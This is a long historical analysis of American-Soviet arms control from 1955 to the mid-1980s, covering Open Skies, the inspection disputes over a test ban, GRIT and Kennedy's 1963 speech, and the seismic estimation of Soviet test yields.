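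On 4 January 1955 Wilson met Secretary of State Dulles and Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, to review the policy. *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 4, 1955* records their arguments. Robert Bowie of the State Department summed up the Defense Department's position as the view that no disarmament would serve American security for the foreseeable future. Wilson's deputy, Robert Anderson, said that the United States would probably keep an agreement more conscientiously than the Soviet Union. He added that the United States would lose its ability to switch industry quickly to arms production, a switch that a totalitarian state could make more easily. General Loper, also from the Defense Department, pointed out that nobody could fully account for past production of fissile material, so no plan could guarantee that nuclear weapons were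 gone.

Wilson added that states tend to cheat on partial disarmament. He cited Germany's pocket battleships as a way round the Washington Naval Treaty, but Germany was not a party to that treaty and designed the ships around the limits in the Treaty of Versailles. He said Communist conduct after the Second World War and the Korean armistice had made him most suspicious.

Dulles doubted that the United States could work out "any disarmament plan with a powerful nation which we did not trust". But he thought it had to keep trying, partly to hold its allies and partly because the world would take a refusal to mean that it wanted to keep its nuclear superiority. Gerard Smith, another State Department official, then asked whether the group agreed that the plan should be as unacceptable to the Soviet Union as possible, an idea he attributed to Loper's paper. Wilson rejected this, and he, Strauss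 and Loper agreed that the government should make an honest effort to find a plan. Loper explained that the armed services did not believe any plan could serve American interests unless Soviet intentions fundamentally changed.

The officials at the meeting considered themselves sincere, though several could hardly imagine terms that the United States ought to accept. The meeting is not evidence that the government had cynically agreed to negotiate for show.

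In March President Eisenhower appointed Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, to conduct a full review. Stassen reported on 26 May, sixteen days after the Soviet offer. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), he recommended that the United States stop proposing to eliminate nuclear weapons and concentrate on preventing surprise attack. Each country would report flights, troop movements and submarine activity in advance, and an unreported movement would be a sign of hostile intentions. Eisenhower agreed that banning the weapons was unlikely to remove the danger. He wanted the control commission to be able to put radar stations anywhere on any continent.

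Stassen's plan could tolerate some cheating. When Vice President Richard Nixon asked about Communist China, Stassen replied that the United States would keep its large nuclear force during the first phase and need not worry much if the Soviets smuggled a few bombs to the Chinese. The timing was bad for the negotiators, because the Soviet Union had moved towards the Western plan for abolishing nuclear weapons in the same month that Stassen told Eisenhower to drop it.

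Government departments had until 1 July to comment. Evangelista's evidence of American opposition includes memoranda from the Joint Chiefs, dated 16 June, and from Wilson to Eisenhower, dated 28 June. A handwritten note on Wilson's memorandum, which the State Department's *Review of Basic Disarmament Policy* reproduces, records that an aide told Eisenhower of its contents the next day. The Reagan administration refused in 1982 to declassify much of this document, and Evangelista obtained the full text only in July 1989, so earlier accounts of the talks lacked an important part of the Defense Department's case.

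### Open Skies

At the Geneva summit on 21 July, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete plans of their military establishments and allow each other to photograph them from the air. Reconnaissance would make it harder to prepare a surprise attack unseen, and Eisenhower presented it as a first step towards disarmament. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, told him that day that the plan was a device for espionage. The Soviet government preferred its own scheme of inspectors on the ground, and Premier Nikolai Bulganin again declined aerial inspection in February 1956.

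Khrushchev's accusation was self-serving, but it had some basis. Eisenhower had approved the development of the U-2 spy plane in late 1954, and U-2s began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956. Open Skies photographs could warn of an attack, but they would also show American planners where to aim. The exchange also favored the United States, because Soviet officials could already learn a great deal about American bases and factories from newspapers, maps and ordinary travel.

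When the subcommittee met again, Stassen announced on 6 September that the United States was placing a reservation on all its pre-summit positions until it had studied methods of inspection. Those positions included the manpower ceilings and the elimination of nuclear weapons, both of which the Soviet Union had accepted in May.

The most damaging evidence about American aims comes from a dinner on 30 December 1955, which Dulles (1955) recorded in *Memorandum of a Conversation*. Stassen told him that his group had become convinced that substantial disarmament would not really be in the American interest. The group thought the best goal was to stabilise forces at about their present level, because the Soviet Union could reverse any reductions more quickly than the United States. Dulles answered that in that case the government could not go on much longer "pretending that we were for reduction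 of armament".

This is strong evidence that Washington did not want the reductions it had advocated, but it was not opposed to every agreement. Stassen still wanted a freeze with inspection. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 274th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956) records him saying four weeks later that having no disarmament agreement was better than having one in which the Soviet Union did not open up and provide considerable assurance against surprise attack. This package appealed to Washington and not to Moscow because a freeze would have preserved the American nuclear lead, and inspection would have revealed much more about the Soviet Union than about the United States.

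### How Dulles explained Soviet concessions

Holsti studied how Dulles's belief system, meaning his whole view of the world, shaped his narrower image of the Soviet Union. He broke down Dulles's public statements as Secretary of State into individual judgments and scored them on separate scales. These scales covered how friendly or hostile Dulles thought Soviet policy was, how strong he thought the Soviet Union was, how successful he thought its policies were, and whether he thought it good or bad in general. Holsti could then see which judgments changed together over time.

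When Dulles described Soviet policy as less hostile, he also tended to describe the Soviet Union as weaker and less successful, but his general opinion of it hardly changed. He assumed inherent bad faith on Moscow's part and explained its better behaviour as forced by weakness. In May 1956, after the Soviet government announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles told reporters he would rather have those men standing guard than making atomic bombs.

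Dulles could have been right that weakness produced any single Soviet concession. A government short of workers may well cut its army for that reason, and Soviet leaders had nuclear weapons to rely on. But he could have explained almost any concession the same way, and a leader who thinks weakness produced one concession may expect more pressure to produce another.

Holsti's evidence comes from public statements, so some of what he measured may have been framing for Congress and the allies. But the private records support Holsti. Dulles told the January meeting that the Soviets would exploit any loophole, and he spoke of "the untrustworthiness of the Communists". The same records also show that Dulles, the American official with the best-documented enemy image, was not the main opponent of an agreement, so his views explain the outcome poorly. He urged his colleagues to keep looking for a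 plan and complained when the government's public position drifted from its real one, while the Defense Department doubted that any plan was worth having. Evangelista also notes the contrast between Dulles's views and the Defense Department's.

### Misperception or deadlock

Evangelista concluded that the game in 1955 was deadlock, not a Prisoner's Dilemma. He used the case to criticize two popular strategies for achieving cooperation. Tit-for-Tat, which answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, assumes that each state acts as a single player, so it leaves out domestic groups that want to keep arming. GRIT assumes that the main obstacle lies in leaders' minds and that a series of concessions can remove it. Neither strategy would have worked on a government whose strongest groups preferred the arms race to the treaty. Evangelista thought scholars should study how coalitions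 inside each country affect its bargaining.

Larson argued that states often fail to cooperate even when their preferences are compatible, because policy-makers misjudge the opponent's motives and dismiss its cooperative signals. Her definition of a missed opportunity requires terms that both sides preferred, or would have preferred, to no agreement. The Soviet offer of 10 May does not meet the first of these alternatives, because Stassen and the armed services understood roughly what Moscow was offering and did not want it.

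The words "would have preferred" are easier to reconcile with Larson's case, because whether an official prefers a treaty depends partly on what he expects the other side to do under it. Suppose an official values real mutual restraint at 10, an arms race at 5, and being the only one to disarm at 0. If he thinks there is a 30% chance that the Soviet Union will cheat successfully, the treaty is worth 7 to him and he will favour it. If he thinks the chance is 60%, the treaty is worth 4 and he will prefer the arms race, even though his values are the same. In the second case, a historian who reads only his recommendation will record a deadlock, although an enemy image produced it.

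Much of the American opposition seems to have rested on distrust of the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs cited past Soviet conduct. Anderson thought the United States would keep its word better than the Soviet Union would, and Loper explained the services' position by pointing to Soviet intentions. Even Stassen's point in December, that the Soviet Union could rearm faster, matters only if the Soviet Union might want to rearm.

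At the January meeting, Loper also suggested that agreement on an Austrian State Treaty or a unified Germany would be an easier way than disarmament to judge whether Soviet intentions had changed. He thought a disarmament agreement would follow such agreements almost as a matter of course. On 15 May the Soviet Union signed the Austrian State Treaty, which ended the occupation of the country and required Soviet troops to leave. The Joint Chiefs' memorandum that Evangelista cites came a month later. Loper had mentioned several tests, including Soviet support for free trade, and one treaty did not meet them all. But the Soviet Union had made a concession he named in advance and gave up territory it had held for ten years, and this apparently did little to change the services' position. It is the best evidence that the services' suspicion went beyond what Bayes' rule would justify.

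Some of the opposition was independent of this suspicion. The problem of hidden fissile material was real, and the Soviet government had admitted it. The United States also had a large lead in nuclear weapons, which would have been useful against almost any rival. Eisenhower's preferences differed from those of his generals. Dulles recalled him saying that if the world could get rid of nuclear weapons, he would not insist on conventional reductions, because American industrial power would deter a general war and help win one.

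It may be impossible to say whether the hostile images or the institutional interests in keeping them came first. Richter (1992), in *Perpetuating the Cold War*, argued that by 1950 extremely hostile images had become embedded in the domestic institutions of both the United States and the Soviet Union. Governments had used the images to raise money and justify new tasks, which gave the institutions carrying out those tasks a reason to defend the images. Politicians also used the images against opponents. An air force that exists to deter Soviet attack will tend to believe such an attack is a danger, whether or not any individual general is biased. On Richter's account, leaders who wanted to change course had to produce evidence that the other side would reciprocate, but hardliners there usually supplied evidence that it would not.

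The Soviet leadership had a similar difficulty. Stalin had used the threat of capitalist encirclement to justify repression at home, and Evangelista notes that after his death moderates avoided talk of a foreign threat for fear of damaging their own reforms. To defend negotiations, they often had to argue that the Soviet Union was strong enough to negotiate. Some Western analysts took this argument at face value and thought Soviet leaders felt confident, even though the nuclear balance then heavily favoured the United States and its allies.

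It remains uncertain whether the Americans were right about Soviet intentions in May 1955. Western analysts generally accept the troop figures that Khrushchev published in 1960, which show large reductions in the later 1950s, so Soviet interest in smaller armies was probably genuine. But that interest is weak evidence of whether the Soviet government would have destroyed all its nuclear weapons when it could have hidden some.

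On balance, deadlock describes the American position in 1955 better than simple misunderstanding does, because American officials would not have accepted the Soviet offer even if they had read it more generously. But the enemy image helped cause that deadlock, and Evangelista's finding does not rule this out. Larson's claim is strongest for the months after the Austrian treaty, when the United States could have tested Soviet intentions with a limited agreement that left it a wide margin of safety.

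### How much inspection a rival can accept

Open Skies also faced a problem that would exist even between two governments that judged each other perfectly. Coe and Vaynman (2019) model this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They argue that fear of cheating can prevent an agreement, even though a state could prove its compliance by allowing inspections, because inspectors would learn more than whether the state was complying.

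In the model, one state might arm and the other might monitor it. The two are dividing something valuable, and arming would give the first state a larger share. A deal saves them the cost of an arms race or war, and the monitoring state can use this saving to reward the other's restraint. The reward ends if it catches the other state cheating.

The first condition for a deal is that cheating must not pay. Leaving out a small discount for delay, it is

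[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ (lambda) is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ (tau) is the chance that monitors catch one that has not yet succeeded. S is the total saving from the deal, G is what the cheater would gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of the programme. The left-hand side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because monitors find the programme or because it succeeds and everyone sees the weapon. The right-hand side is the expected profit from cheating. This condition gives the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating.

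The second condition is that the monitoring state must not gain more from exploiting what it learns than from keeping the deal. If photographs would help it win a war or an arms race more easily, it may prefer to break the deal, and the other state will refuse to be photographed. This limits how much monitoring the inspected state can safely allow. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than that, no deal is possible.

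The numbers in this Open Skies example are illustrative. Suppose the two sides have 200 units to divide, and an arms race would waste 25, leaving 92 for the United States and 83 for the Soviet Union. A secret Soviet programme would use 3 units and have a 20% chance of producing a weapon that raises the Soviet share by 100, to 183. The expected net gain from cheating is therefore 20 − 3 = 17 units. If the Soviet Union receives all 25 units saved by avoiding the race as a reward for restraint, monitoring must catch at least 60% of violations to deter cheating, since (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6) × 25 = 17.

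The Soviet Union could also expel the aircraft and arm openly. It would then have a 20% chance of 183 and an 80% chance of 83, for an expected value of 100 after subtracting the cost of 3. A deal must give it at least that much, which leaves no more than 100 for the United States. Suppose that American intelligence alone would catch 20% of violations, and that each additional ten percentage points of detection from overflights would reveal enough about Soviet targets to raise the United States' payoff from a conflict by 4.

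| Chance of catching a violation | Expected Soviet loss from cheating (must be at least 17) | What the United States could get from a conflict (must be at most 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 | 92 |
| 40% | 13 | 100 |
| 60% | 17 | 108 |
| 80% | 21 | 116 |

No row meets both conditions, because deterring Soviet cheating takes a detection rate of at least 60%, but the Soviet Union is safe only up to 40%. The full model would widen the gap, because access also changes what each side gets after a deal breaks down, which can only raise the 60% threshold.

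Any one of three changes would make a deal possible. First, if the aircraft could detect a forbidden programme without revealing anything else of military use, the second condition would always be met and 60% detection would be enough. Coe and Vaynman show that without this trade-off a workable deal always exists, however strong the temptation to cheat. Second, if American satellites could catch 60% of violations by themselves, the Soviet Union would not need to admit anyone. Third, the deal could limit weapons in a way that makes cheating less valuable. If the secret weapon were worth 50 instead of 100, the expected profit from cheating would fall to 7, and a detection rate of 10% would deter it. Stassen was using this logic when he said he could live with a few smuggled bombs.

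Better cameras alone might not have helped, because technology that improves monitoring can also improve espionage, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out. War on the Rocks has raised the same problem for verifying AI agreements.

The size of the problem depends on the state being inspected. Coe and Vaynman contrast open countries with secretive ones. Inspectors would learn little that was not already public in a country with a free press and civilian-owned facilities, but a country whose government hides its military strength, economic condition and internal dissent risks more from the same inspection. In 1955 the Soviet Union was the more secretive country and also the weaker nuclear power.

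The Soviet rejection of Open Skies was weak evidence of bad faith, although Strauss and Stassen both treated Soviet openness as a test of intentions. In the appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman prove that without a deal a state will stay closed even when everyone already knows it is arming. It does so to avoid giving its rival an advantage in a conflict, not to hide that it is arming. An honest but vulnerable Soviet Union would therefore probably have rejected Open Skies, and so would a dishonest one.

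Other governments have refused inspection for similar reasons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that general limits on arms would have required because it feared exposing its military weaknesses. France insisted on them because it wanted to be sure that Germany remained weaker. The powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspectors. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after it had suspended its weapons programmes, because Saddam Hussein's government thought the United States would use them to help overthrow it. American intelligence agencies still concluded in 2002 that the programmes continued. They had little direct evidence, but they did not expect any because Iraq had a record of concealment.

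Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out the enemy image, since both sides know everything except whether the other is secretly arming. But their historical evidence concerns how severe policy-makers *thought* the trade-off was, and an enemy image can affect that too. A Soviet leader who was sure that Eisenhower wanted target lists would consider very little access safe, and an American who was sure that Moscow would cheat whenever it could would consider a great deal of access necessary. The gap between these two levels in 1955 was due partly to bombers and closed societies, and partly to what each government expected the other to do.

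## Nuclear test bans, 1958 to 1990

Open Skies would have required the Soviet Union to let the United States photograph the whole country from the air. A ban on nuclear tests required much less access, perhaps a few visits a year to places where tremors had been detected. American, British and Soviet negotiators argued over those visits from 1958 to 1963. By early 1963 their public proposals differed by only about four visits a year, but they never agreed on a number and instead signed a treaty that required no visits.

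### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

An underground explosion and an earthquake both send seismic waves through the Earth, and a distant seismometer records only the waves. An explosion pushes the rock outwards in every direction. Most earthquakes come from two blocks of rock sliding past each other, so the ground first moves outwards at some stations and inwards at others. Analysts can see this difference in the records of a large event. In a small one, the Earth's background trembling hides the first movement, so analysts could mistake a small bomb for one of the many small earthquakes in the Soviet Union each year.

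In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out what a monitoring system could do. According to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), they concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. The scientists left unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide when an inspection was needed. Soon afterwards, the American government produced new data suggesting that the conference had greatly understated the problem of earthquakes. Burr and Montford note that these data were wrong, but the data helped widen the disagreement at the talks in late 1959.

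Pharo (2001) describes the laborious steps of an inspection in *New knowledge structures or just common ground?*. Seismic stations would register a disturbance, analysts would decide whether it was suspicious, and a team would go to the area, drill and test samples of earth for radioactivity. Under the American proposals, the team would have had at least 500 square miles to search. The radioactivity from an underground test might cover only 150 square feet, or about one part in 93 million of that area, so a team could search the right area and still find nothing. Christian Herter, who succeeded Dulles as Secretary of State, was willing to accept an imperfect system because the risk of being caught would discourage cheating, but conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad one.

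### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The three governments stopped testing while they negotiated. This informal moratorium began in the autumn of 1958 and lasted almost three years. According to *Working with the Adversary* (2023), by the American defence research organisation CNA, the talks came under strain from doubts about verification, pressure at home to resume testing, and each side's wish to win over world opinion.

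At Vienna in June 1961, Khrushchev told President John F. Kennedy that the Soviet Union would not resume testing until the United States did. On 30 August his government announced that it would resume, and two days later it exploded the first bomb of a huge series. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, report expert estimates that the series took at least six months to prepare, and more likely a year. They conclude that preparations must have been under way by March. Khrushchev therefore gave his assurance while his engineers were preparing the tests, though he may not have made the final decision by then.

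That summer the Americans had offered to let Soviet or neutral experts inspect American test sites for signs of preparation, if the Soviet Union would do the same. Soviet officials called the idea impractical. This refusal was stronger evidence of bad faith than the rejection of Open Skies, since the visits would have covered only test sites and the Soviet Union had something to hide there.

American suspicion was therefore partly right, although the record doesn't show that the Soviet Union had cheated in secret. A panel Kennedy appointed reported in August that hidden Soviet tests were feasible and that there was no evidence either way. The greater danger turned out to be a sudden, open break. The Soviet Union could prepare for one in secret, but Kennedy believed that if he prepared a large test series, the news would leak and the world would treat it as a decision to test.

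### From twenty inspections to seven

The dispute over underground tests came to centre on how many inspections a year each country would accept. The table lists the offers for Soviet territory given in Time's *world test ban chronology* and the diplomatic records.

| Date | American request | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| May and June 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
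| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February to April 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | 7 | none |

The Americans based their figures on inspecting a sample of about one in five of the events that instruments could not identify. In May 1961 Arthur Dean, who led the American delegation, proposed twelve inspections for up to 60 seismic events above a set magnitude, and one more for each additional five events, up to a maximum of twenty inspections. The request could fall as instruments improved. If the number of unidentified events fell from 60 to 35, for example, inspecting one in five would require seven inspections instead of twelve.

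Seven inspections would have been a real improvement on three, but neither number would have made a cheater certain to be caught. If a country hid five tests among 60 unidentified events and inspectors chose which events to visit at random, they would have a 23% chance of visiting at least one test with three inspections, 47% with seven, and 69% with twelve. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events, and worse if they often failed to find the radioactivity from a test.

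Dean also thought that a government allowed two or three inspections a year would in practice have only one to use, because it would always want to keep an inspection in reserve for the rest of the year.

In January 1963 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that inspection was generally unnecessary, and that he was offering two or three inspections a year "solely for the purpose of removing the remaining differences". On that view, the number was a concession rather than a sample, so there was no technical reason to prefer seven to three, and an American request for more looked like an attempt to get something else. Khrushchev had told Kennedy in Vienna that more than three would amount to espionage. Later he told the British ambassador that the Western scientists who favoured inspections were trying to bring spies into the Soviet Union.

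The Americans believed the opposite, that instruments could not identify every seismic event. To them, a government that allowed only three visits, and wanted to control those, seemed to be leaving itself room to cheat. Pharo writes that American officials saw Soviet control of the inspections as the negation of international control. Given what each side believed about seismology, its suspicion of the other's proposed number of inspections was reasonable. A friendlier tone would have done little to bring those beliefs closer together, but better instruments could have done so in time.

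Each side was also partly right about the other's motives. President Eisenhower said in early 1959 that inspection would help open Soviet society to "qualified observers", and this hope influenced American policy. Khrushchev also had a military reason for secrecy. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". Kennedy seems not to have recognised this at the time. In December 1962 he told Khrushchev that he did not fully understand why inspections gave Khrushchev such difficulty (Kennedy 1963, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*).

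### What Dean told Kuznetsov

The two sides also disagreed about what the Americans had offered, which may have made the gap look harder to close. In the autumn of 1962 Dean had two conversations in New York with Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister. Afterwards the Soviet side believed, or at least claimed, that the United States would accept between two and four inspections a year. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept those terms. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned only a figure between eight and ten, and said he had hoped the Soviet Union would match this American reduction by raising its own figure.

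*Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963) gives the American version. Kuznetsov read out a message from Khrushchev that set a maximum of two or three inspections, and reminded Dean that he had earlier spoken of a "small" number. To clarify what he had meant by small, Dean explained the one-in-five formula and said the figure of twelve could come down, but to nearer eight or ten than two or three. By his account, Kuznetsov answered, "then there can be no agreement." Dean insisted that nobody could have misunderstood him.

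Dean wrote this in February 1963, when the disagreement had become public and he had a reputation to protect. But he said that he had reported the figures to Washington at the time, and the aide who was with him confirmed them. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* adds that there was no interpreter, and that Dean recalled saying only two of the eight to ten inspections had to be in areas without earthquakes. The two numbers and the word "small" would have been easy to confuse in an informal conversation.

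Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, may also have caused confusion. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who had visited Moscow, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk about a conversation with a Soviet official named Zhukov. According to Rusk's record, *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*, Zhukov claimed that Wiesner had also said two or three inspections would be enough. Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked" when Kennedy rejected the offer. This account passed through several people before Rusk wrote it down. Still, the Soviet side named two different Americans as sources, which makes an honest mistake more likely than an invention.

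Zhukov also said that Khrushchev needed his policy of seeking agreements with the West to produce results. If so, the misunderstanding probably did some damage, because Khrushchev had offered three inspections believing that this would settle the matter, and he would have had trouble explaining to sceptical colleagues why he should now offer seven. The Americans had already come down from twenty and thought it was the Soviets' turn to move. Each government could believe that the other had taken its concession and asked for another.

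Even so, the misunderstanding does not explain why the talks failed. Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five inspections, but the Soviet Union never offered more than three. The governments also disagreed about what an inspection would involve. In a joint letter to Khrushchev of 15 April 1963 (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, 1963), Kennedy and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan described an impasse in which Khrushchev wanted to settle the number first and the details later, while they doubted that they could agree on a number before they knew how the inspections would work. Both positions made sense, because seven visits under Soviet escort might be worth less than three by a team free to go where it needed to.

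Some powerful Americans opposed a complete ban on any terms. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the United States could keep its superiority in nuclear weapons "only through an energetic test program in all environments". Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought the country would be at greater risk without a ban than with one. Kennedy and McNamara may have been in a perceptual dilemma, but the Chiefs' preferences look more like deadlock. Their testimony against a treaty could have defeated it in the Senate.

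### A treaty without inspectors

When talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The negotiators removed the dispute over inspection by turning to a ban that left out underground tests, and they agreed on a text in ten days. The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The parties needed no inspectors because they thought their own instruments could detect a significant test in those places from a distance.

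The Western governments had offered much the same terms before Khrushchev accepted them. On 3 September 1961, two days after the Soviet Union resumed testing, Kennedy and Macmillan proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere with no international inspection. Jacobson and Stein call this almost revolutionary, because the Western powers had never accepted national detection systems as sufficient. In August 1962 they proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, in a draft that became the basis of the treaty.

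Pharo instead thinks Soviet interests had changed. The Soviet Union probably did not have a significant capacity to test underground until 1963. It could then give up atmospheric tests without letting the United States pull further ahead. (The first Soviet underground explosion that Jacobson and Stein list was in February 1962.) It had also broken openly with China, which wanted to test its own bomb, and a popular treaty would isolate the Chinese government. This explanation fits the dates and the continued arms race, but Pharo wrote without evidence from Soviet archives and presents it as a plausible hypothesis.

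The exemption for underground tests helped win over the American military. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the government continued testing and improved its own monitoring. These conditions were concessions made to secure ratification, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The treaty ended the radioactive fallout from American, British and Soviet tests, but it made underground testing routine and did not slow the development of weapons.

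### Kennedy's speech as a test of GRIT

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni offered a different explanation, that Kennedy had begun a process of mutual concession with a speech at American University on 10 June 1963. Etzioni called this process the Kennedy experiment, and it is the best-known historical case for Osgood's strategy, GRIT.

Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reproduces several rules that Osgood laid down. A government should announce each initiative publicly before carrying it out, as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invite the other side to reciprocate. It should choose varied initiatives that the other side cannot predict, and take larger risks only as the other side responds. It should continue its initiatives for a considerable time, even if the other side does not reciprocate at once.

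The events of June look much like this. Kennedy gave a speech calling for an easing of the Cold War and announcing that the United States would stop testing in the atmosphere. Khrushchev called it the best by an American president since Roosevelt. Five days after the speech he ordered a halt to strategic bomber production, and within ten days the two governments had agreed to install a hotline. The treaty followed in the summer. On Etzioni's account, the process stalled in the autumn because it was working too well. The Soviet Union had begun to propose its own initiatives, West Germany was objecting, and with an election approaching the administration no longer wanted more agreements.

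Kennedy did not plan any of this as GRIT. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. Etzioni could still be right, since a strategy can work for someone who doesn't know about it. But the case tested only the first step of Osgood's method, because Kennedy had no planned series of initiatives to continue when the other side hesitated.

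The timing is a more serious problem, because Kennedy and Macmillan had offered in April, two months before the speech, to send senior representatives to Moscow, and had already proposed the treaty that Khrushchev would accept. The moratorium on atmospheric tests was also a weak signal, because the United States had finished a long series of them in November 1962 and so gave up little. Halting bomber production may have been a small sacrifice for the Soviet Union too, if it already meant to rely on missiles.

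The Soviet position on inspection is a sharper test of whether the speech made Khrushchev less afraid of American intentions. If it had, he should have become more willing to admit inspectors. Instead, five weeks after the speech, he withdrew the few inspections he had been offering. The speech may still have made it easier for him to sign a treaty he already had reasons to want. That would explain why the agreement came in July and not later, but not its terms.

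Evangelista's objection that GRIT neglects domestic opponents of arms control applies here too. Kennedy could get the Joint Chiefs to accept a limited treaty because it let them go on testing. No gesture towards Moscow would have persuaded them to accept a complete ban.

*The Limited Test-Ban Agreement* (Bonham, Sergeev and Parshin, 1997) also looked for a change of mind, using exchanges between Kennedy and Khrushchev. The researchers diagrammed how each leader connected causes and outcomes, and a graduate assistant who did not know the purpose of the study produced similar diagrams. They found that Kennedy usually reasoned from specific causes to specific effects, for example from a Soviet veto over inspections to a lack of progress. Khrushchev tended to describe broad historical processes, such as a movement towards peace that the West was obstructing. As agreement approached, Khrushchev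 sometimes adopted Kennedy's style, and each leader restated the other's arguments in his own terms. The researchers thought that the Cuban missile crisis had helped to create this shared way of thinking, and that the shared thinking made the treaty possible.

Pharo objects that Khrushchev had already argued from cause to effect in Vienna, more than a year before the missile crisis, and that Kennedy had used both styles since 1961. The texts were also meant to justify a negotiating position, so they are better evidence of framing than of belief. These objections seem to refute the claim that the two leaders could not understand each other until 1963. They may still have chosen more accommodating language once they wanted an agreement, but in that case the language resulted from their wanting one and did not cause it.

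### One magnitude, two yields

The next American-Soviet limit on testing, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, which required each side to judge the size of an explosion. Neither government ratified the treaty until 1990, but both pledged to observe the limit. The Reagan administration later accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. Most of the suspicious tests were at Shagan River, part of the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan.

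Seismologists estimate the yield of an explosion from its magnitude with the formula

m = a + b log₁₀(Y),

where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants that they work out from explosions of known yield. The constant a depends heavily on the rock beneath the test site. To find the yield, they turn the formula round:

Y = 10^((m − a) ÷ b).

American scientists knew the yields of enough Nevada tests to fit the constants there, but the Soviet Union kept its own yields secret. The rock deep below Nevada absorbs more of the energy of P waves, the fast compression waves that arrive first, so a bomb there registers a lower magnitude than an equally large bomb at Semipalatinsk. Evernden and Marsh (1987) attributed this magnitude bias to variations in the Earth's crust and upper mantle. Applying the Nevada constants to Soviet tests without correcting for this difference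 would overestimate Soviet yields.

One published calibration for Shagan River has a = 4.48 and b = 0.79. The table compares it with a Nevada-type formula that has the same b but an illustrative a of 4.24, chosen so that a test at the legal limit appears to be about twice its actual size.

| Magnitude | Yield with the Shagan River constants | Yield with the lower constant |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 84 kilotons | 169 kilotons |
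| 6.1 | 112 kilotons | 226 kilotons |
| 6.2 | 150 kilotons | 303 kilotons |

Every explosion in the table complies with the treaty under the first formula, allowing for rounding, and violates it under the second. A difference of only 0.24 in one constant changes the result because the magnitude scale is logarithmic.

American specialists first estimated some Soviet tests at around 300 kilotons, according to *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, a critique by the conservative Heritage Foundation. In 1977 the Carter administration introduced a correction for bias, which lowered the estimates. The Heritage Foundation presented this as a way to avoid confronting Moscow. It also argued that analysts can compare tests at the same site very accurately, and that the pattern of Soviet testing strongly suggested violations.

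The administration may have had political reasons to welcome the correction, but those don't affect whether it was right. Accurate comparisons between tests can't show whether it was right either. They can show that one explosion was twice as large as another, but not whether the yields were 75 and 150 kilotons or 150 and 300.

Seismologists looked for evidence that did not depend on the Nevada formula. Surface waves travel through the Earth's outer layers and are less affected by the hot rock deep under Nevada. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* estimated the yields of some Soviet tests from these waves, then used those estimates to calibrate the P-wave magnitudes of others at the same site. The results, for tests from 1976 to 1982, confirmed a large bias. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) later compared P-wave magnitudes with two other measures of size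 for 96 explosions at Shagan River.

Even with the right constants, an estimate has a margin of error. If the Soviet Union had tested ten bombs at exactly 150 kilotons, about five of the estimates would have come out above the limit by chance. Whether an observer saw those five as violations might depend on whether they already expected the Soviet Union to cheat. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, treated the treaty's verifiability and Soviet compliance as separate questions. The distinction mattered because uncertainty in a measurement is not evidence of a violation, though it is a reason to want a better measurement.

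From 1983 the Reagan administration asked for hydrodynamic measurement instead. Technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads through the rock. The wave's speed reveals the yield. This method avoids the problem of bias, but someone has to be at the other side's test site before the explosion.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban, wanting to keep testing, misrepresented the uncertainties of seismic monitoring and then called them a fatal flaw. Van der Vink and Paine were not neutral either. Paine appears to be the congressional staff member who, one scientist recalled, helped persuade members of Congress to support a moratorium. But their charge is consistent with the administration's wider policy, which included declining to join a Soviet moratorium. A government that wanted to keep testing had little reason to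 conclude that distant instruments were good enough to monitor a ban.

### American instruments in Kazakhstan

Mikhail Gorbachev announced that Soviet moratorium in August 1985, a few months after he became party leader and said it would continue into 1986 if the United States joined. The Reagan administration refused and suggested that the Soviet Union might still be carrying out small tests.

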